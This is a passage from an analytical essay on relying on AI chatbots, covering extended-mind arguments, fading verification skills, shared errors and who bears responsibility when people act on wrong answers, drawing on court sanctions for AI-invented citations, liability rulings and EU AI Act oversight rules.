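If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing people without their tools is a misleading way to measure their "real" ability, just as taking away Otto's notebook would be a misleading way to test his memory. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems that combine brains and tools, and that generative AI continues this. He cites the board game Go, in which human players' moves became more novel after programs began to beat the best of them. Skill may therefore shift from doing the work to directing the tool that does it.

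Clark and Chalmers mention four features that make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind. A chatbot has only some of them.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| It is always at hand and he uses it regularly | Yes | Often, on a phone |
| He can easily get information from it | Yes | Yes, but the answer depends on how he asks |
| He automatically accepts what it contains | Yes | Only if he doesn't question it |
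| It contains the information because he once consciously accepted it | Yes | Usually not, because the answer is new to him |

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary, but it helps explain why the third is harmless for Otto. He can accept what the notebook contains without question because he put it there himself. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answers the same way may be accepting something false. If she checks them, she is treating the chatbot as an outside source, much as she would a pharmacist. A chatbot that stored her own notes and returned them unchanged would be much closer to Otto's notebook.

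Even if a chatbot did count as part of someone's mind, its answers might still be wrong, as memories often are. Good decisions depend on how well the person and the chatbot perform together, and that depends partly on how well the person directs it. People often learn to direct work by first doing it themselves. An experienced programmer can probably oversee AI-written code better than a student who has never written any. We can safely forget long division because calculators almost never get it wrong, but a pharmacist still needs to know enough to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

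### When the ability to check fades

There is much less evidence about how reliance on AI affects people's ability to check work than about how it affects their ability to do it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of checking a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement, because the trial doesn't show what happens in people who don't train. The paper cites a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which conversations with an AI improved people's judgements of such claims while they had access to it, but their accuracy without it fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so accuracy may have fallen because participants got tired of the task.

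*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a better test. Researchers would first measure how well people judge claims without AI, then randomly assign them to different kinds of practice, some with AI. One or two weeks later, everyone would judge new claims without AI. To find out whether people lose the ability to check a chatbot in particular, researchers could use the chatbot's answers as the claims.

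If people do get worse at checking AI's answers, they may not notice. Suppose a pharmacist checks 1,000 of a chatbot's answers, of which 50 are wrong. He catches 40 of the errors and misses 10. Some years later, he checks another 1,000 answers, again with 50 errors, but catches only 20 and misses 30. Three times as many errors now reach patients, but because he finds half as many as before, it looks to him as if the chatbot has improved.

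He may then check less often and get even less practice. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as he gets worse at it. In the earlier example, a $10 check that caught 80% of errors was worth making if an error would cost more than $250. If he catches only 40%, an error would have to cost more than $500 to justify the check.

Relying on the chatbot can therefore stop being justified even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Suppose that when the pharmacist started using it, he would have made 20 mistakes in 1,000 answers on his own, but only 10 by using the chatbot and checking its answers. He was right to rely on it then. Now that he misses 30 of its mistakes, he would do better to work alone if he still had his old skill. But he may have lost that too, and might now make 40 mistakes on his own. The chatbot would then still be his best option, although his patients would be worse off than if he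 had never used it. This could happen even if relying on the chatbot was the more accurate choice at every step.

A more accurate chatbot can make up for a decline in the pharmacist's ability to catch errors. If it gets only 10 answers in 1,000 wrong and he catches 40% of those errors, he will miss six, fewer than he missed at first. The decline does more harm on questions where the chatbot improves little, such as those about rare combinations of drugs. But better systems also give people fewer errors to practise on, so people may get worse at catching the ones that remain.

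A pharmacy could test how well its staff catch errors by occasionally planting a wrong answer among the real ones and telling them afterwards whether they caught it. Some airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The tests would also give staff practice, but the pharmacy would have to make sure that no planted answer reached a patient.

### When everyone asks the same systems

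Hila argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models reliably pass on what people have already established but can't supply the understanding behind it. The more reliable the models are, the less reason anyone has to work through the grounds for a claim. If one pharmacist stops thinking about why drugs interact, pharmacology suffers little, because others still think about it. Hila is concerned that if most people stop, fewer will be able to correct old claims or establish new ones.

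Hila argues that people who can't evaluate a claim themselves should evaluate the reliability of its source, and that they have a duty to understand the grounds for claims in their own field. His argument rests on incentives, but he doesn't measure how people respond to them. Some pharmacists, for example, might use the time they save to study harder cases.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related risk, that people's opinions and ways of thinking will converge. If most people use systems trained on overlapping data for similar purposes, they may get the same account of a problem and overlook the same evidence. The paper mostly describes what could happen with future systems, but it cites research suggesting that language models already influence people's choice of words, and an estimate that AI has written all or part of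 about 9% of newly published US news articles.

AI-written text can also mislead other AI systems. In an example from Marchal and colleagues, a system preparing a report on market sentiment finds a fictional story about a company's collapse and presents it as news. Other systems then repeat it. Someone who looks for confirmation will find several sources that seem independent but all come from the same story.

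Shared errors can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate. Suppose 21 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of a system that is right 90% of the time, each person will be right more often, but the majority will be right only 90% of the time, because everyone will be wrong whenever the system is.

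Real colleagues often learned from the same textbooks, so their errors aren't independent and the loss would be smaller. A more accurate system could also outweigh the loss, since a system that was right 99% of the time would beat the vote. On moral and political questions, where people may not agree on a right answer, the harm would be that people consider fewer possibilities.

AI could also make groups' thinking more varied. Marchal and colleagues suggest a system could argue against a team's consensus or draw attention to a minority view. A hospital committee could get this benefit without losing its members' independent opinions if they all wrote down their conclusions before anyone consulted the system.

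## Who is responsible when someone acts on a wrong answer?

Suppose a pharmacy chain's website has a chatbot that runs on a language model licensed from a developer. The chatbot tells the woman with the blood thinner that ibuprofen is safe for her. She takes it for a week and ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. She could blame herself for not ringing the pharmacist, the chain for offering the chatbot, or the developer for selling a model that makes such mistakes. If one of the chain's pharmacists had passed the chatbot's answer on to her, she could blame him too, or the chain as his employer. Whether anyone should pay for her lost wages is a separate question, because the law sometimes makes people pay for harm that wasn't their fault.

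### Control and knowledge

Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that, on the usual view, people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible, because he knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. An operating manual gives the user control because he can learn from it what the device will do, and our common knowledge of candles serves as an unwritten manual.

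Nobody can write such a manual for a chatbot, because its developer can warn that some answers will be wrong but can't say which ones. Still, everyone involved in the woman's case had some control and could have known something useful.

| Who | What they can control | What they can know |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to act on the answer or ask someone else | Her own medicines, and that chatbots make mistakes |
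| Employer of someone who uses a chatbot at work | Which tools staff use and how long they have to check | How much work staff get through, and which errors came to light |
| Firm that deploys the chatbot | Whether to offer it, and for which questions | Complaints and past conversations |
| Developer | Training, testing and safeguards | Error rates on many kinds of question |

People can also be to blame for not knowing something they should have found out. A pharmacy chain that never tests its chatbot on common drug interactions can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know about the errors. The woman has a better excuse, because she had no practical way to test the chatbot and may have assumed a pharmacy had done so.

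One party's blame also need not reduce another's. If the chain had ignored ten complaints about the same mistake, it would be just as much at fault whether or not the woman should have rung the pharmacist.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that nobody meets the conditions for blame for what some machines do. He imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and changes its own settings. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift's behaviour depended on what it had learned since the sale, and neither could the building's owner. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold them responsible, and he calls this lack of anyone to blame a *responsibility gap*.

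Matthias rejects the objection that some human could almost always have checked the machine's answer. In a footnote about a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, he calls requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis a "trivial solution", because the program is meant for places that have no expert and nobody would need it if an expert were always there. He adds that people can't supervise a system that works too fast for them or has information they lack.

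This reply works for a remote clinic without a pathologist, but less well for most questions people ask chatbots. The woman could have rung a pharmacist, and a lawyer can look up a case. A tool can also be useful even if someone checks all its answers, because confirming an answer is often quicker than finding one. A lawyer might need an afternoon to find a relevant case but only a few minutes to confirm that it exists.

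Unlike the lift, most chatbots also don't change their weights while people use them. The developer can therefore test the version it releases, but still can't predict every answer.

A more general problem for Matthias is that people can control whether to use a system even if they can't control each thing it does. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. He also says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, doesn't help settle who is responsible for an error. But suppose the pharmacy chain knows that its chatbot gets 3% of drug questions wrong, and customers ask 100,000 a year. The chain can't tell which 3,000 answers will be wrong, but it can foresee that some of them will hurt people, so it is responsible for deciding to run that risk.

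A responsibility gap may remain when everyone took reasonable care but the answer was still wrong. Matthias gives an example that doesn't involve learning machines. A technician on Earth remotely steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with a 20-minute delay, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. A legislature could likewise require firms that deploy chatbots to insure their users against serious harm. The woman would then get her lost wages without proving that anyone was at fault.

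### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had too little control to deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators concluded from a misleading reading that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that designers had given them poor information and managers had put off repairs.

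In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back on. Elish writes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over. When the pilot then fails, the official explanation is likely to be pilot error, even if years of watching the autopilot have left the pilot badly prepared.

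She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

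The operator is not always blamed for an accident involving a computer. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated they had received none. The technicians had no way of knowing, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She suggests that people are more likely to blame the operator straight after a widely reported accident. Her evidence is a handful of cases and their press coverage, so it shows how such blame arises but not how common it is.

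The idea fits some uses of chatbots much better than others. A call-centre worker who has 40 seconds to approve each AI-written reply is in much the same position as the control-room operators, but a lawyer with a week to prepare a brief usually isn't.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have said more about lawyers than about other users of generative AI. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers whose chatbot had generated assurances that its cases were real. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that their brief cited seven nonexistent cases and listed a real judge as having helped decide one. According to the legal data company Vaquill, the penalty was $5,000, and the court found bad faith partly because the lawyers had consciously avoided learning the truth. The court therefore treated their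 deliberate failure to find out much as it would have treated knowledge that the cases were fake.

In 2023, a lawyer could still say he hadn't known that a chatbot could invent cases. In February 2026, Judge Elrod, writing for a federal appeals court in Fletcher, held that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse. The lawyer in that case had filed a brief containing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of the quotations were attributed to real cases, an error that Elrod described as now common. The court concluded that the lawyer had used AI to draft most or all of the brief and had checked none of it, and ordered her to pay $2,500.

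Two other recent cases show that courts don't accept AI review as a substitute for a lawyer's own checking. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. The judge found bad faith and added that citing cases he hadn't read was enough to break the rules. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

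Lawyers are responsible for checking an AI tool's answers even when the tool was made for lawyers. In United States v. Farris, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research product from the company behind Westlaw. The appeals court held that lawyers must verify what they submit "no matter the tools" they use (quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The court removed the lawyer from the case and refused to pay him for his work, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

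Judges agree less about how serious an unchecked citation is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, called one lawyer's complete failure to confirm her citations "reckless" but praised her honesty about it. The law firm Kegler Brown compares Farris with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same spring and finds that the two courts agreed on the duty to verify but differed over how harshly to punish lawyers who don't.

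Penalties also depend on what lawyers do after someone notices the error. Elrod found the lawyer's explanations in Fletcher evasive, and the court wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer swore that she checks every citation by hand against legal databases. The judge replied that even one such check would have exposed the fakes, and ordered her to pay $2,500. The size of a fine is a poor measure of how harshly a court judges reliance on AI, because part of the fine may be for misleading the court.

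### Who pays besides the lawyer

When several people work on a document, each may assume that someone else has checked it. In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The partner had used ChatGPT and knew that other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer told the court that he didn't regard checking cases as part of his final review. If three reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, fewer than 1% of errors get through, but they all get through if each reviewer leaves the checking to the others.

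The firm had some control over this. It had once required lawyers to get approval before using AI in briefs, but later dropped that rule and told them to review the output carefully instead. The partner had already published an article about the dangers of unverified AI, so more information about the risk would probably not have helped. The firm needed to assign someone to look up every case.

The client in Flycatcher had the least control but suffered one of the worst consequences. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against it, so it lost without a decision on its arguments. National Law Review reports that in October she ordered the client's lawyer to personally pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Clients choose their lawyers and can sue them for malpractice, but most can't tell whether a citation is real. Ending the case may stop a lawyer who has ignored repeated warnings,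 but it also punishes a client who relied on him to use his legal knowledge.

### How many cases there are

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. According to Vaquill, it listed 2,184 of them on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries. Lawyers accounted for 587, including four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from the first nine months or so of 2026. *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that on 10 November a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to lift sanctions on a lawyer that included removing him from a case.

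These figures don't show how often lawyers rely on AI without checking. As Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database leaves out fake citations that no court has discussed. It also includes decisions that ended in a warning. The rise may reflect more use of AI, more careful judges and opponents, or more people reporting cases to the database. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly.

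The entries suggest that fines alone give lawyers little reason to check. By Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment is $3,000. If a brief has 60 citations and each has a 1% chance of being invented, the chance of at least one fake is about 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Even if courts caught every fake and always imposed a $3,000 fine, the expected fine would be about $1,360. Checking all 60 citations at five minutes each would cost $1,500 if the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking becomes clearly worthwhile once she counts the possible damage to her client, her reputation and the other side. Professional duties exist partly to make people take such losses into account.

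### Professional rules

Some courts have written new rules for AI, and others have decided they don't need any. The Fifth Circuit, Elrod's court, considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after many commenters said lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents. Florida's court rules now require filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Florida's rule seems better than the Fifth Circuit's proposal in one respect, because it covers every citation, whether or not the lawyer admits to using AI.

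The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in 2024, is more flexible. How much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task, and managers must set clear policies for their firms, as Vaquill notes. This fits the rule that checking should increase with the likelihood of an error and the harm it could do. For example, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents has to read them, but one who asks for a livelier opening paragraph has little to verify.

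Guidance for doctors also leaves the final responsibility with the professional. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical licensing boards, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be able to give reasons for following or departing from them. The standard is sensible when a doctor can assess the recommendation. It is harder to meet if the system gives only a probability, or if its written explanation doesn't reflect how it reached its result. The doctor's best reason for following the recommendation may then be that the hospital tested the system on similar patients and found it accurate. She can give that reason only if the hospital has done so and told her.

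### Firms, developers and disclaimers

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered what a firm owes to someone who believes its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to.

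The tribunal rejected both arguments. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) presents the ruling as ending the defence that "the AI did it". That goes a little far, because a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. But its reasoning would apply easily to the pharmacy chain, which controls its website and knows its products better than its customers do.

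Warnings about errors have sometimes helped developers in court. In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had soon realised that the claim was false. The ruling doesn't establish that a disclaimer protects a developer from a claim by someone who was harmed by believing a wrong answer, because the journalist, unlike Moffatt, had not been misled.

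Product liability law often distinguishes a defective object from wrong information. In Krone, a 2021 case, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for hours instead of minutes, and a reader's skin reacted badly. The European Union's highest court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A wrong answer about ibuprofen is much like the horseradish advice. But in Garcia v. Character Technologies, which a mother brought after her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let claims about the design of a chatbot app go forward in 2025. She separated defects in the app from the ideas expressed in it. Under that approach, the woman would have a better claim if she argued that the developer failed to make the chatbot ask about other medicines than if she objected to the sentence it wrote. The parties in Garcia later agreed to settle, so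 no court decided whether the app's design was defective.

Disclaimers have a legitimate use if they give people information they can act on. "Check this with a pharmacist if you take a blood thinner" would have given the woman information she lacked and an easy way to use it. A firm that knows where its chatbot tends to fail shouldn't escape blame by posting only a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

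### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act places some of the responsibility for oversight on the people who build and deploy a system. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to sort job applications or to help judges research the law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

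These rules could make moral crumple zones less common, because an employer can't meet them just by naming someone as the overseer. But making people aware of automation bias may not help much by itself, because users in experiments often missed errors despite general warnings. Authority to override a system also does little good if the overseer has no time to examine its output.

The duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, the duties won't cover much of what people ask chatbots. A general-purpose chatbot usually wouldn't count as high-risk when someone at home asks it about ibuprofen or a private lawyer uses it to help write a brief.

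### When it is fair to make the user verify

A duty to verify is fair only if people can carry it out with reasonable effort and expense. It is largely fair to lawyers, who already had to read the cases they cited before chatbots existed, so checking a chatbot's citations isn't an additional burden. Checking also needn't be expensive. Elrod lists several well-known websites where anyone can read court decisions, including Google Scholar and CourtListener.

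People who represent themselves can check whether a case exists on the same websites as lawyers. Judging whether a real case supports their argument is much harder, because it takes legal training. A court could reasonably penalise both lawyers and laypeople for citing a nonexistent case, but be more lenient with laypeople who misunderstand a real one.

Employers can require staff to check AI output without giving them enough time to do it. Suppose a clinic expects a nurse to approve 100 AI-written notes a day, and she needs two minutes to check each one properly, or three hours and 20 minutes in total. If the clinic allows her one hour, she can check only 30 notes, and the clinic has in effect decided that the other 70 will go unread. She may be to blame if she hides this or uses the hour badly, but the clinic is to blame for errors in the notes she had no time to read. The software company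 that aimed to double its engineers' output faced a similar choice about how much code its staff would review. Time pressure is a weaker excuse for lawyers who can turn down work or ask a court for more time, though a junior lawyer may not be free to do either.

A seller should also share the blame for a mistake if its marketing encouraged the customer to skip verification. If an advertisement promises to save a law firm ten hours of research a week, but verifying the results properly takes eight, the product really saves two. Emphasising the ten hours and mentioning verification only in the terms of service encourages lawyers to skip it. A lawyer who does so still has her duty to the court, because the judge and the client never saw the advertisement and depend on her. But she may have a good claim against the seller for part of what the mistake cost her.

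### When it might be negligent not to ask

In a famous American case from 1932, The T.J. Hooper, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs' owners were still at fault, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In a later case he expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

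B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. This has the same form as the earlier rule for checking an answer, and it applies just as well to asking a system in the first place.

Suppose a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug interaction in one prescription out of 500, and each such mistake causes $50,000 of harm on average. If a system would catch half of these mistakes, consulting it would save $50 per prescription (0.002 × 0.5 × $50,000). If a query costs $1 of her time, she seems negligent not to consult it. But the system may also persuade her to change a prescription that was right. If it did so once in 500 prescriptions, with equally serious results, those errors would cause $100 of harm per prescription, more than the $50 saved. Whether she should consult the system therefore depends on how doctors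 perform when using it, which tests of the system alone can't measure.

Courts are usually more cautious with doctors than Hand was with tug owners. They tend to ask what competent doctors customarily do, so a doctor is unlikely to be negligent for ignoring AI if most of her colleagues ignore it too. In a well-known exception, Helling v. Carey (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not testing a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma. Doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40, because the disease is rare at that age, but the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight. Most other courts haven't followed this decision. The decision would be most relevant to a tested program that checks prescriptions for drug interactions, which is also cheap and usually harmless. It gives less support for requiring doctors to consult a general-purpose chatbot, since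 people who used one to work through medical scenarios did no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

The case for using a system is strongest where no expert is available. Matthias's cancer program would sometimes frighten healthy patients, because its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. But in a village without a pathologist, a health worker who refused to use it might leave cancers undiagnosed. She could be at fault for that if she had good evidence that the program was accurate and could send patients elsewhere for a second test. This would be true even though nobody in the village could check the program's results.

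Lawyers may come under a similar duty. The American Bar Association's opinion says that lawyers might eventually need generative AI to do some tasks competently. If a quick AI search would have found a precedent that decided the case, a client could reasonably ask why her lawyer didn't run one. The lawyer would still have to read the precedent before citing it.
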